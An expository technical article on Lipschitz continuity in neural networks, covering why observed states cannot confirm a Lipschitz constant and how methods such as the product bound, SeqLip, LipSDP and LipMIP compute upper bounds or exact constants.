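# Lipschitz Continuity of Trained Neural Networks on Observed States, and How It Is Tested

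## What it means for a network's map to be Lipschitz on observed states

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A trained neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the coordinates that represent a word, into another, using weights fixed by training. Researchers proving results about a network often assume that it is Lipschitz because this lets them apply what they know about one input to nearby inputs.

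Nobody can run a network on all its possible inputs, so an engineer runs it on real or test data and records the vectors that occur. A state is any vector that the map under study acts on, such as an input embedding, the activations of a layer, or the memory of a recurrent model. The observed states are the finite set of states on record. Many arguments need the Lipschitz condition to hold only for states that actually occur, but for most purposes the record cannot confirm even this weaker condition.

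### The condition and its constant

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, call a map f Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. A map with constant 2 is also 3-Lipschitz, and papers sometimes quote a valid L that is larger than the constant. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), among the functions with constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the sigmoid's exact constant is 1/4, its slope at zero. Proofs that used 1 remain valid, but their results are weaker than they could be.

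The Lipschitz condition can be limited to points x and y in a chosen set of inputs. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a paper on how language models learn artificial "impossible" languages, states it this way. The constant then depends on both the map and the set. It is the global constant if the set is the whole input space, and the local constant at a point if the set is a small neighbourhood of that point.

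For two distinct points, the difference ratio is the output distance divided by the input distance. The Lipschitz constant on a set is the supremum (the least upper bound) of the difference ratios over all pairs in the set. In exact arithmetic, any single ratio is therefore a lower bound on the constant. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every pair, usually one that starts from the weights. *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) gives both for five trained versions of a network that generates trajectories. Sampling gave lower estimates between 2 and 4, and the upper bounds from the weights were 10 to 40 times larger, so each true constant lies somewhere between its estimate and its upper bound.

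### Derivatives, norms and coordinates

The Lipschitz constant can also be expressed in terms of derivatives. The Jacobian of f at a point is its matrix of partial derivatives, and the Jacobian norm is the largest factor by which that matrix stretches a small change. For Euclidean distances, this norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Scaman and Virmaux state that for a Lipschitz map on the whole of ordinary n-dimensional space, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian norm. This also applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, because such networks lack a derivative only on a set of zero volume.

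If the Jacobian norm of f is at most L throughout a convex domain, then f is L-Lipschitz there. A domain is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The change from f(x) to f(y) is the sum of the small changes along the segment from x to y, and the Jacobian norm limits each of them. Without convexity, the rule can fail. For example, let f be 0 on the interval from 0 to 0.4 and 1 on the interval from 0.6 to 1, and leave it undefined in between. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the difference ratio between 0.4 and 0.6 is 1/0.2 = 5. A finite set of observed states doesn't contain the segments between them, so small Jacobian norms at those states don't limit the difference ratios between them.

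The constant also depends on how one measures distance. Luo and colleagues define a version with one norm for inputs and another for outputs, and the choice of norms can change the constant greatly. For example, on vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the map that returns its input unchanged has a constant of √4096 = 64 with inputs measured by their largest absolute coordinate and outputs by Euclidean length, but a constant of 1 with the two norms swapped.

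The Lipschitz constant can also depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, studies language models that feed a hidden state back into themselves. He notes that one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the matrix that converts it into word scores, leaving every predicted probability unchanged. The same change of coordinates can alter the Lipschitz constant of the map from one hidden state to the next. For example, a map that sends (a, b) to (b, 0) has constant 1. If the first coordinate is expressed in units ten times smaller, the same map sends (a, b) to (10b, 0) and has constant 10. A claim that the constant is below 1 therefore applies to a particular state, in particular coordinates, under particular norms.

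### Four claims under one name

An author who writes that a network is Lipschitz on the states that matter may mean any of four things.

- The map is Lipschitz everywhere: one L serves every pair of points in the space. Hong assumes this of the map that advances the hidden state.
- The map is Lipschitz on a bounded region that contains the observed states. *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (2026), on networks that reconstruct the hidden state of a physical system from measurements, relies on constants "on the relevant compact domain".
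- The map is Lipschitz near each observed state: every such state has a small ball around it, with a local constant for that ball.
- The map is Lipschitz only between observed states: one L serves every pair in the record, and nothing follows for any other point. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, state one of their results for a map that is Lipschitz "on the latent states visited by the rollout", a rollout being a sequence of states that a model generates by feeding its output back in.

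Even a simple function can be Lipschitz on every bounded region but not on its whole domain. The function x² has slope 2x, so its Lipschitz constant on the interval from −R to R is 2R, but it has no finite constant on the whole line. Timor and colleagues use a quadratic reward in one of their benchmarks, so they restrict the test to a bounded domain. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) points out that dot-product self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, also has no global constant unless its inputs are limited.

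A network's map is often automatically Lipschitz on a closed and bounded region. A map is locally Lipschitz if each point has a neighbourhood on which it is Lipschitz, and *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations* (2020) states the standard result that a locally Lipschitz map on a compact space is Lipschitz. Most common network layers are locally Lipschitz, so some constant L exists, though it may be very large. Authors also sometimes restrict a map to a bounded region unnecessarily. Hong does this for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, arguing that it saturates. But saturation only flattens the function, and Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 for all scores.

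In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how a language model's average answer, coded as a vector, moves when a perturbation δ shifts the model's internal state. They assume that within a ball of radius ρ around the original state, the answer moves by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at the centre, plus a remainder of length at most ½H‖δ‖². The answer therefore moves by at most (‖J‖ + ½Hρ)‖δ‖. This inequality compares each perturbed state only with the centre of its own ball, not with other observed states.

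A map can have small slopes near every observed state and large difference ratios between observed states, or the reverse. The two-interval function above is flat near every point of its domain but has a difference ratio of 5. The function 0.01·sin(5000πx), observed at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, is an example of the reverse. It is zero at all six points, so every difference ratio between them is zero, but its slope at each is about 157. This is a variant of an example in *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2026), which shows that a function's derivative can be anything even when the error in its values is tiny.

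### Any finite set passes

A network's map always satisfies the Lipschitz condition when only observed states are compared. Any n distinct states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each pair has a finite difference ratio, and the largest of these ratios serves as L. The argument uses no property of the network, so it also applies to a table that assigns random numbers to the states.

Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, define exactly this quantity, the largest ratio over a chosen list of pairs, and their definition shows why the states have to be distinct. Their distance may ignore some coordinates, so two different histories can lie at distance zero. If the outputs for such a pair differ, the authors set the value to infinity, since no L can satisfy the condition. The same thing can happen to a careless record of a network.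 Suppose the engineer stores one layer's activations and leaves out a memory that also feeds the next step. Two stored states can then coincide while the outputs differ. (Rounding can produce the same symptom on a plain rerun.)

A Lipschitz assumption can also be trivial when it covers all of a model's possible inputs. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses image generators that refine an image over many sampling steps, and it assumes that the model is Lipschitz on all its inputs. But the paper's numbers have b binary digits after the point, so two distinct inputs differ by at least 2⁻ᵇ in some coordinate. The paper also assumes that no output coordinate exceeds B in size. Any such model has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 2B·2ᵇ, which is 131,072 for B = 1 and b = 16. Only the further condition that L stays the same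 as the problem grows can fail. The paper's theorem replaces the long run of sampling steps with a number of rounds proportional to L, so a bound of 131,072 would make the replacement useless.

The same is true of the assumption in Zeng and colleagues' proof that an encoder from text to vectors is Lipschitz in edit distance, the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Two different sequences are at least one edit apart. If the encoder returns vectors of length 1, no two outputs are more than 2 apart, so the assumption always holds with L = 2, even if the encoder gives very different vectors to texts with similar meanings.

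Saying that a network's map is "Lipschitz on the observed states" is informative only if the claim gives a value for L and says how L changes as more states are observed. New states can raise the largest ratio of output distance to input distance, but never lower it. For some functions, this ratio can grow without limit. For example, observing the square root function at 0 and 1/k² gives a ratio of k, so no single L works for every finite set of observations between 0 and 1, even though each set has its own L.

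### A steep sigmoid seen at six points

The sigmoid f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−1000(x − 0.5))) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 in a very narrow interval around x = 0.5. Suppose the observed states are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

The output is nearly 0 at the left three points and nearly 1 at the right three. The derivative, 1000·f(x)·(1 − f(x)), is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ at 0.4 and 0.6 and smaller at the other four points. The largest difference ratio is 5, from the pair 0.4 and 0.6, where the output rises by almost exactly 1 over a distance of 0.2. The true Lipschitz constant is the slope at x = 0.5, which is 1000/4 = 250.

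The derivatives at the six states are close to zero, so on their own they make the function look flat. Comparing pairs of states gives a better estimate of the maximum slope, but it is still too low by a factor of 50. Checking small neighbourhoods hardly helps, because balls of radius 0.09 around the six states cover 90 per cent of the interval from 0 to 1, and the slope stays below 0.05 in all of them. The slope exceeds 5 only within about 0.0053 of the midpoint, which is roughly one per cent of the interval.

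Adding states brings the truth out, but unevenly:

| Spacing of the grid | Number of states | Largest difference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 231 |
| 0.0001 | 10,001 | 249.8 |

The figure computed from pairs of states is 5 with both 6 and 11 states, then rises to 50 at the next refinement. Someone waiting for it to level off might stop at 11 states and miss that increase. The 11-state grid happens to include x = 0.5, so taking the derivative there would already give 250.

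A gain of 1,000 is extreme, and a given trained network may contain nothing like it. But the example is also easier to test because it has only one dimension, which a grid can cover. In 64 dimensions, a grid with spacing 0.1 would need more than 10⁶⁶ points.

### What observed pairs can refute

The failure seen with the sigmoid is general, as a 1934 theorem due to E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney shows. *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations* states that if a real-valued function is L-Lipschitz on a subset A of a metric space, then some L-Lipschitz function on the whole space agrees with it on A.

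The proof is a formula. Sanjuan and colleagues write it out for a finite set A, with d for distance:

- lowest extension: the maximum, over a in A, of f(a) − L·d(x, a);
- highest extension: the minimum, over a in A, of f(a) + L·d(x, a).

In one dimension, the highest extension is the minimum of a set of V-shaped functions, one for each observed point. Each V has its tip at the recorded value and sides of slope L. The minimum is L-Lipschitz because every V is. It fits the data because, at each observed point, that point's V equals the recorded value and no other V is lower, since the recorded values satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Every L-Lipschitz function that fits the data lies between the lowest and highest extensions, which differ at any state by at most 2L times the distance to the nearest observed state.

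For the sigmoid data with L = 5, the band at x = 0.3 runs from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0.5 it shrinks to the single value 0.5, because only a straight line can rise from 0 to 1 between the observations on either side without exceeding a slope of 5. With L = 250, the band at x = 0.5 runs from −24 to 25. The function always stays between 0 and 1, so the observations put no useful limit on its value at the midpoint when L is that large.

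Recorded observations can refute a proposed L but cannot confirm it. A single pair whose ratio exceeds L refutes it, as the pair 0.4 and 0.6 rules out L = 4. If no recorded pair exceeds L, the theorem supplies a function that fits every observation and obeys L, so the observations cannot refute L. For the six points, the formula gives such a function with constant 5, but with any larger number, such as 250 or one million, it gives another function that fits equally well and has slopes of exactly that size beside each observed state.

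Networks usually return vectors. Applying the formula to each output coordinate separately may increase the Lipschitz constant by a factor that depends on the number of coordinates, as *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes. For Euclidean distances, Kirszbraun's theorem provides an extension with the same constant, so the full argument also holds for vector outputs.

The network's Lipschitz constant may still be knowable, because the theorem covers only what follows from recorded pairs, and someone who has the weights has more information than that.

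### What the assumption is for

Which of the four claims an argument needs depends on the pairs of states that its proof compares.

A robustness guarantee must cover unrecorded inputs that an adversary might substitute for a recorded one. Suppose a classifier's scores are L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and on some image the top score leads the next by m. A perturbation of length r changes the gap between two scores by at most √2·L·r, so the label cannot change for any r below m/(√2·L). With m = 2, this radius is 0.28 if L = 5 and 0.0057 if L = 250. The guarantee therefore needs an L that holds throughout the surrounding region. If the largest ratio observed between recorded inputs were 5 but the region required L = 250, using the observed value would certify a radius fifty times too large.

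Error bounds for learned dynamics limit the difference between a model's predicted state and the true state at the same step. Hong shows that if each step adds a root-mean-square error of at most e and the map is L-Lipschitz, the error after H steps is at most e·(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1), or e·H when L = 1. Over 50 steps, the multiplier is about 10 for L = 0.9, 50 for L = 1 and 1,164 for L = 1.1, so small differences in L can decide whether the bound is useful. A global constant can also make a valid bound very loose. Timor and colleagues bound how far errors in a learned model distort the return of a policy (its discounted total reward), and test the bound on 525 configurations. The bound held in all of them, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65.

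Observed states are sometimes enough to check a Lipschitz hypothesis. Timor and colleagues prove a result about the step v(z) = f(z) − z that a model takes from state z. If v is ε-Lipschitz on the visited states, with ε below 1, then one minus the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps is at most ε²/(2(1 − ε)), so the steps point in nearly the same direction when ε is small. The proof compares only consecutive states of the rollout. Anyone with a recording can therefore check the hypothesis completely for that rollout by computing the ratio of the change in v between consecutive states to the distance between them.

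Proofs about language models use both the global and local forms of the Lipschitz condition. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* needs a Lipschitz constant for a whole transformer and obtains one by showing that each layer is Lipschitz, so the exception for attention matters there. Zeng and colleagues use their assumptions to bound the risk of hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unfounded.

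In a recent vehicle study, Spotorno and colleagues state the Lipschitz assumption explicitly and quantify it. They train models on simulated driving. An encoder compresses half a second of recorded signals into a latent vector of 64 numbers. A predictor takes that vector and the upcoming steering, throttle and brake commands, and forecasts the latent vector of a later window. The assumption is that, for any fixed commands, the predictor is L-Lipschitz on the image of the encoder, which is the set of all latent vectors that reachable driving conditions can produce. This set is larger than any set of recorded states but smaller than the full 64-dimensional space.

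If the predictor has Lipschitz constant L, accurate predictions prevent the encoder from merging situations with different futures. Suppose each prediction is within ε of the true future vector, and two situations have true future vectors a distance D apart. By the triangle inequality, D is at most 2ε plus the distance between the two predictions, which is at most L times the distance between the latent vectors. The latent vectors must therefore be at least (D − 2ε)/L apart, a guarantee that weakens as L grows.

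Spotorno and colleagues say the assumption "holds for a finite network with some constant". This is not true of every finite network, because some that use attention have no such constant, but it is true of their predictor, which is built from tanh layers with normalised weights. They calculate that each 0.02-second step of the predictor can stretch distances by a factor of at most about e^0.02, so over one second L is at most about e, or 2.718. They also took 10,000 random pairs of latent vectors for each model trained from one of their three random seeds and measured the ratio of output distance to input distance. The largest observed ratio had a median of at most 1.14 in every training condition. The upper bound and the lower estimate are within a factor of about 2.4, which is unusually close.

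The guarantee is still coarse, because with ε set at the 95th percentile of the prediction error, the distance 2ε/L is 3.3 to 6.0 times the typical distance between nearest neighbours in latent space. The authors give this as a reason to measure neighbourhoods directly. The bound also covers only the predictor. When they changed past commands slightly and traced the effect through the encoder, the predictor and the readout into physical units, the models' one-second responses were five to nine times as large as the simulated vehicle's.

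## Upper bounds computed from the weights

Anyone with a network's weights can compute an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant without running it on any input, but the bound can be thousands of times larger than the true constant. In this section, a state is an input to the network.

### Multiplying the layers

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates affine layers, which send x to Wx + b, with layers of ReLU units. With K affine layers it computes

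f(x) = W_K · ReLU(… ReLU(W₁x + b₁) …) + b_K.

The bias b cancels when one subtracts two outputs of the same affine layer, so the layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. ReLU never increases a distance, because |max(0, s) − max(0, t)| ≤ |s − t| in every coordinate. Two states a distance d apart are therefore at most ‖W₁‖·d apart after the first layer and at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·d apart after the second. Continuing to the last layer gives the product bound:

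L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends this bound to any function that automatic differentiation software can handle. They also compute the norm of a convolution layer without writing out its matrix, which would be enormous. The bound takes little enough computation to use on large image classifiers.

The product bound is often very loose, because each factor is the most its layer can stretch any direction, and different layers may stretch different directions most. For example, a network with weight matrices W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), a ReLU between them and no biases computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), because the second matrix undoes the scaling of the first. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. Fifty such pairs, with a ReLU between every two matrices, still compute (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)),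 since applying ReLU repeatedly is the same as applying it once. The true constant is therefore still 1, while the product bound is 10¹⁰⁰.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear on any region of input space where no unit switches on or off. With one hidden layer, the matrix on such a region is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of W₂DW₁ over the on/off patterns that inputs can produce. Twenty hidden units have about a million possible patterns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

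Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method for every such network would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known one. Their proof starts from one of these problems, maximising a convex quadratic function σᵀHσ when every coordinate of σ lies between 0 and 1. The maximum is at a corner of the cube, but an n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. They choose the two weight matrices so that the squared norm of W₂·diag(σ)·W₁ equals σᵀHσ and each on/off pattern of the hidden units occurs for some input. Computing the network's Lipschitz constant therefore solves the quadratic problem.

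Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) study single-output networks and measure input changes by either the largest coordinate change (the ℓ∞ norm) or the sum of the coordinate changes (the ℓ1 norm). Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, they prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c above zero, where d is the size of the network's description. For small c, this factor is almost proportional to d. Both theorems concern the worst case, so a given trained network may be much easier to analyze.

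### Bounding one ReLU layer at a time

The product bound equals the true constant only if every ReLU layer aligns the direction the previous matrix stretches most with the direction the next matrix stretches most. A ReLU layer can only switch coordinates off, which limits how closely it can align the two. Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, calculates this limit.

SeqLip first writes each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where Σ holds the stretching factors and U and V hold the directions. It then splits each inner Σ into two equal square roots and gives one to the ReLU layer before the matrix and the other to the ReLU layer after it. The first and last matrices keep their Σ whole. This cuts the network into K − 1 factors, each with a single ReLU layer in the middle:

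‖Σ̃ᵢ₊₁ · Vᵢ₊₁ᵀ · diag(σ) · Uᵢ · Σ̃ᵢ‖,

where Σ̃ is the part of Σ that the factor received. SeqLip maximises each factor over all σ with entries between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results.

For the single pair of diagonal matrices, the only factor contains both matrices whole, and SeqLip gives exactly 1. For fifty pairs, every inner factor is 1, because √10·√0.1 = 1. The two end factors are √10 each, because each contains an outermost matrix whole. SeqLip therefore gives 10, while the product bound gives 10¹⁰⁰.

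Scaman and Virmaux calculate that each ReLU layer would cut the bound by a factor of π in an ideal case, where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the directions are randomly oriented. For five affine layers, the total reduction would be a factor of about 97. The reduction is much smaller in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two variables, where a fine grid search approximates the true constant well.

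| Affine layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers SeqLip improves on the product bound nearly eightfold and is still 144 times the grid-search value.

SeqLip applies to Euclidean distances over the whole input space. It is a proved upper bound only when the maximum over σ is computed exactly, and trying every pattern is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which can stop below the maximum, so its result is an estimate that may be too low. They found an error of at most 1 per cent wherever they could check. The largest network they treated is AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, for which the product bound is 3.62 × 10⁷ and greedy SeqLip gives 5.45 × 10⁶.

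These figures are too large to give a useful robustness guarantee. If AlexNet's top score leads the next by 2, the product bound certifies the label only against perturbations shorter than about 4 × 10⁻⁸. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one pixel by a single level out of 256 is a perturbation about 100,000 times longer. Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether AlexNet's true constant is close to the bounds.

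### One optimisation problem for all the layers

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, a method that analyzes the network as a whole. LipSDP compares two runs of the network and uses one inequality for each hidden unit. Let s be the difference between the unit's inputs in the two runs, and t the difference between its outputs. The slope of ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so t lies between 0 and s, and t(s − t) ≥ 0. The same is true of tanh and the sigmoid.

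Write Δx for the difference between the two network inputs and Δf for the difference between the two outputs. The aim is to prove ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0, one for each hidden unit, such that

‖Δf‖² + Σ 2λᵢtᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and the tᵢ. The sum is never negative for a real pair of runs, so dropping it leaves the inequality that was wanted. Since each sᵢ and Δf are linear in Δx and the tᵢ, the condition amounts to a certain symmetric matrix having no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves to the global optimum.

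For the pair of diagonal matrices, the first coordinate has s = 10Δx and Δf = 0.1t. With weight λ = 0.01, the left side is 0.2tΔx − 0.01t², which equals Δx² − (Δx − 0.1t)² and so is at most Δx². The same argument works for the second coordinate with λ = 100. So ρ = 1, and the bound equals the true constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions that trade accuracy for speed. LipSDP-Neuron uses one λ per unit, as above, while LipSDP-Layer uses one λ per layer. In the diagonal example, the best shared λ is 50.005, which gives a bound of 50.005, so LipSDP-Layer removes only half of the product bound's excess.

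The version they presented as most accurate, LipSDP-Network, is wrong. It adds constraints that link pairs of units, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample. For two units i and j, the added constraint is

(tᵢ − tⱼ)·((sᵢ − sⱼ) − (tᵢ − tⱼ)) ≥ 0.

In particular, the unit whose input rises more would never have the smaller rise in output. This is true when both units start from the same point, but it can fail when they don't. In an example from Pauli and colleagues, one ReLU unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. The first unit's input rises more, but its output doesn't change, while the second unit's output rises by 1. The left side is then (−1)·(0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

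The error can make the result useless. Pauli and colleagues construct a network of two tanh units that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. This network satisfies the conditions of LipSDP-Network for any positive ρ, however small. The proof for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer doesn't use the faulty constraint, and Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for those two.

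Fazlyab and colleagues report that on networks with five hidden layers, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gives tighter bounds than SeqLip and nearly matches the true constant. The evidence for the near match is weaker than it looks. They compare their bounds with ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖, the norm of the weight matrices multiplied together, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. It can be larger than the true constant. Take

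f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1).

The first unit is on only when x > 0 and the second only when x < −1, so no input turns both on and the slope never exceeds 1. Multiplying the weights gives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, which is the slope the network would have if both units were on at once.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, define a "formal" Lipschitz constant that allows every activation pattern, whether or not any input produces it. For the function above, it is 2. SeqLip and LipSDP both compute upper bounds on the formal constant, so better optimisation can't bring their bounds below it. Neither method uses the biases, which help determine which patterns occur. For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues give a semidefinite program whose optimal value is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant for Euclidean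 distances. They show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of this program. Its bound is therefore within the same factor of the formal constant, but how far the formal constant exceeds the true one depends on the network.

LipSDP's bound, like SeqLip's, holds for Euclidean distances over the whole input space. Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to run LipSDP-Neuron on a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. Their largest network, with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 hidden units, took about as long, but only because they cut it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Multiplying bounds can overestimate the Lipschitz constant, which is also the weakness of the product bound. In the chain of fifty diagonal pairs, a single cut between a W₁ and its W₂ raises the bound from 1 to 100.

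### Exact constants on a bounded region

Most arguments about observed states don't require a bound for the whole input space. Jordan and Dimakis compute the Lipschitz constant exactly over a bounded region, such as a box around one state. Their method, LipMIP, uses a mixed-integer program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities when some variables can only be 0 or 1.

The input x is a set of ordinary variables confined to the region. Each ReLU unit gets a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Both the network's output and its gradient then involve only linear operations and products of the form y = a·z. If z is known to lie between l and u, four linear inequalities enforce that product:

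l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and z − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the left-hand pair forces y = 0, and when a = 1, the right-hand pair forces y = z. The solver then searches the region for the input at which the gradient has the largest norm.

LipMIP treats the input as a variable in its optimization problem, so it counts an activation pattern only if some input in the region produces it. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1), it gives the true constant, 1. The method requires that the units' switching boundaries don't coincide in special ways. This condition fails only for a set of weights of zero volume. The method covers the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

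LipMIP's running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. The largest architecture that Jordan and Dimakis specify has three hidden layers of 40 units. For networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden units, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, LipMIP took 69 seconds per box on average. Stopping the solver early still yields a valid upper bound. On one set of small trained networks, it took 51 seconds to reach a bound guaranteed to within 10 per cent and 60 seconds to compute the exact answer.

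Exact answers also make it possible to measure the errors of other methods. In the table below, the digit column covers ℓ∞ boxes of radius 0.1, and the synthetic column covers the whole unit cube for networks with ten inputs.

| Method | Type of result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random points | lower estimate | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP with the 0/1 restriction dropped | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
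| FastLip (interval bounds) | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| Greedy SeqLip | estimate | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

The last two rows partly reflect a mismatch of norms and regions. Both methods give Euclidean constants for the whole space, and Jordan and Dimakis multiplied these by the square root of the number of inputs (a factor of 28 for the digits) to get valid ℓ∞ figures. They also tested LipSDP in the version that Pauli and colleagues later refuted, so those figures are weak evidence about LipSDP-Neuron. The row on random points matters most to anyone relying on samples. A thousand sampled gradients underestimated the true constant by a third or more, even on a cube with only ten dimensions.

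Jordan and Dimakis also followed a small network with two inputs through 1,000 passes over its training data, computing the exact constant every 25 passes. The constant rose during training, and so did the absolute errors of the other methods. Some of the growth in error would have occurred even if the relative errors had stayed fixed, because the constant was growing. Still, the result means that a method's accuracy on freshly initialised weights is a poor guide to its accuracy on trained ones.

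The same experiment shows why it is risky to compare training methods by a loose bound. Penalising the squares of a network's weights, a common way to keep it smooth, tends to shrink the product bound, but in this experiment it raised the exact Lipschitz constant above that of a network trained with no penalty. Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the network, lowered the exact constant the most.

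### Local bounds for larger networks

Larger networks need a method that bounds the Lipschitz constant within a region instead of computing it exactly. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which FastLip uses. Starting from a box of inputs, it computes a range for the input to each ReLU unit. If the range is entirely positive, the unit's derivative is 1 throughout the box, and if it is entirely negative, the derivative is 0. Otherwise the derivative could be either, so the method uses the interval from 0 to 1. It then applies the chain rule backwards through the network to get a range for every entry of the gradient.

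For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1) on the interval from 1 to 2, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the bound is exactly 1. On the interval from −2 to 1, both units are undecided. Interval arithmetic adds their largest possible contributions to the slope and gives 2, because it does not account for the units never being on together. Smaller boxes leave fewer units undecided, so these methods suit small neighbourhoods of observed states better than large regions.

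Linear bound propagation bounds each quantity with one linear function below it and another above it. This preserves some of the dependence between quantities from layer to layer, which is lost when each quantity has only a lowest and a highest number. Researchers had already used the technique to bound the outputs of networks, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors. Shi and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), also apply it to the gradient computation, to bound the Clarke Jacobian. At a kink, where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist, the Clarke Jacobian includes the limits of nearby derivatives and all their weighted averages. Their main technical step is a formula for the linear functions that enclose the derivative terms, with a proof that the enclosure is as tight as possible in a specified sense.

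The result is a proved upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. Shi and colleagues report the tightest bounds among the non-exact methods they compared, with much less computation than mixed-integer programming, which they say fails on even slightly larger networks.

To bound the difference ratio between two observed states, these methods need a single box that contains both. A larger box leaves more units undecided, which loosens the bound.

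### What theory proves about width and training

Each of these methods computes one upper bound for one trained network. Theorists have also studied how large the Lipschitz constant typically is and how it depends on the network's width (the number of units per layer).

The firmest results are for untrained networks with random weights. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Heindl and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks under a generalised form of He initialisation, a standard method for setting random starting weights. It determines the Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer up to a fixed numerical factor. For deeper networks of fixed depth and large width, its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor logarithmic in the width. The upper bound grows exponentially with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants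 of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis from Euclidean distance to all ℓᵖ norms and leaves trained ReLU networks to future work.

In *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Felix Krahmer and co-authors prove upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant that don't grow with width. The bounds hold for smooth activation functions, at random initialisation and throughout "lazy" training. They apply at finite widths, not only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

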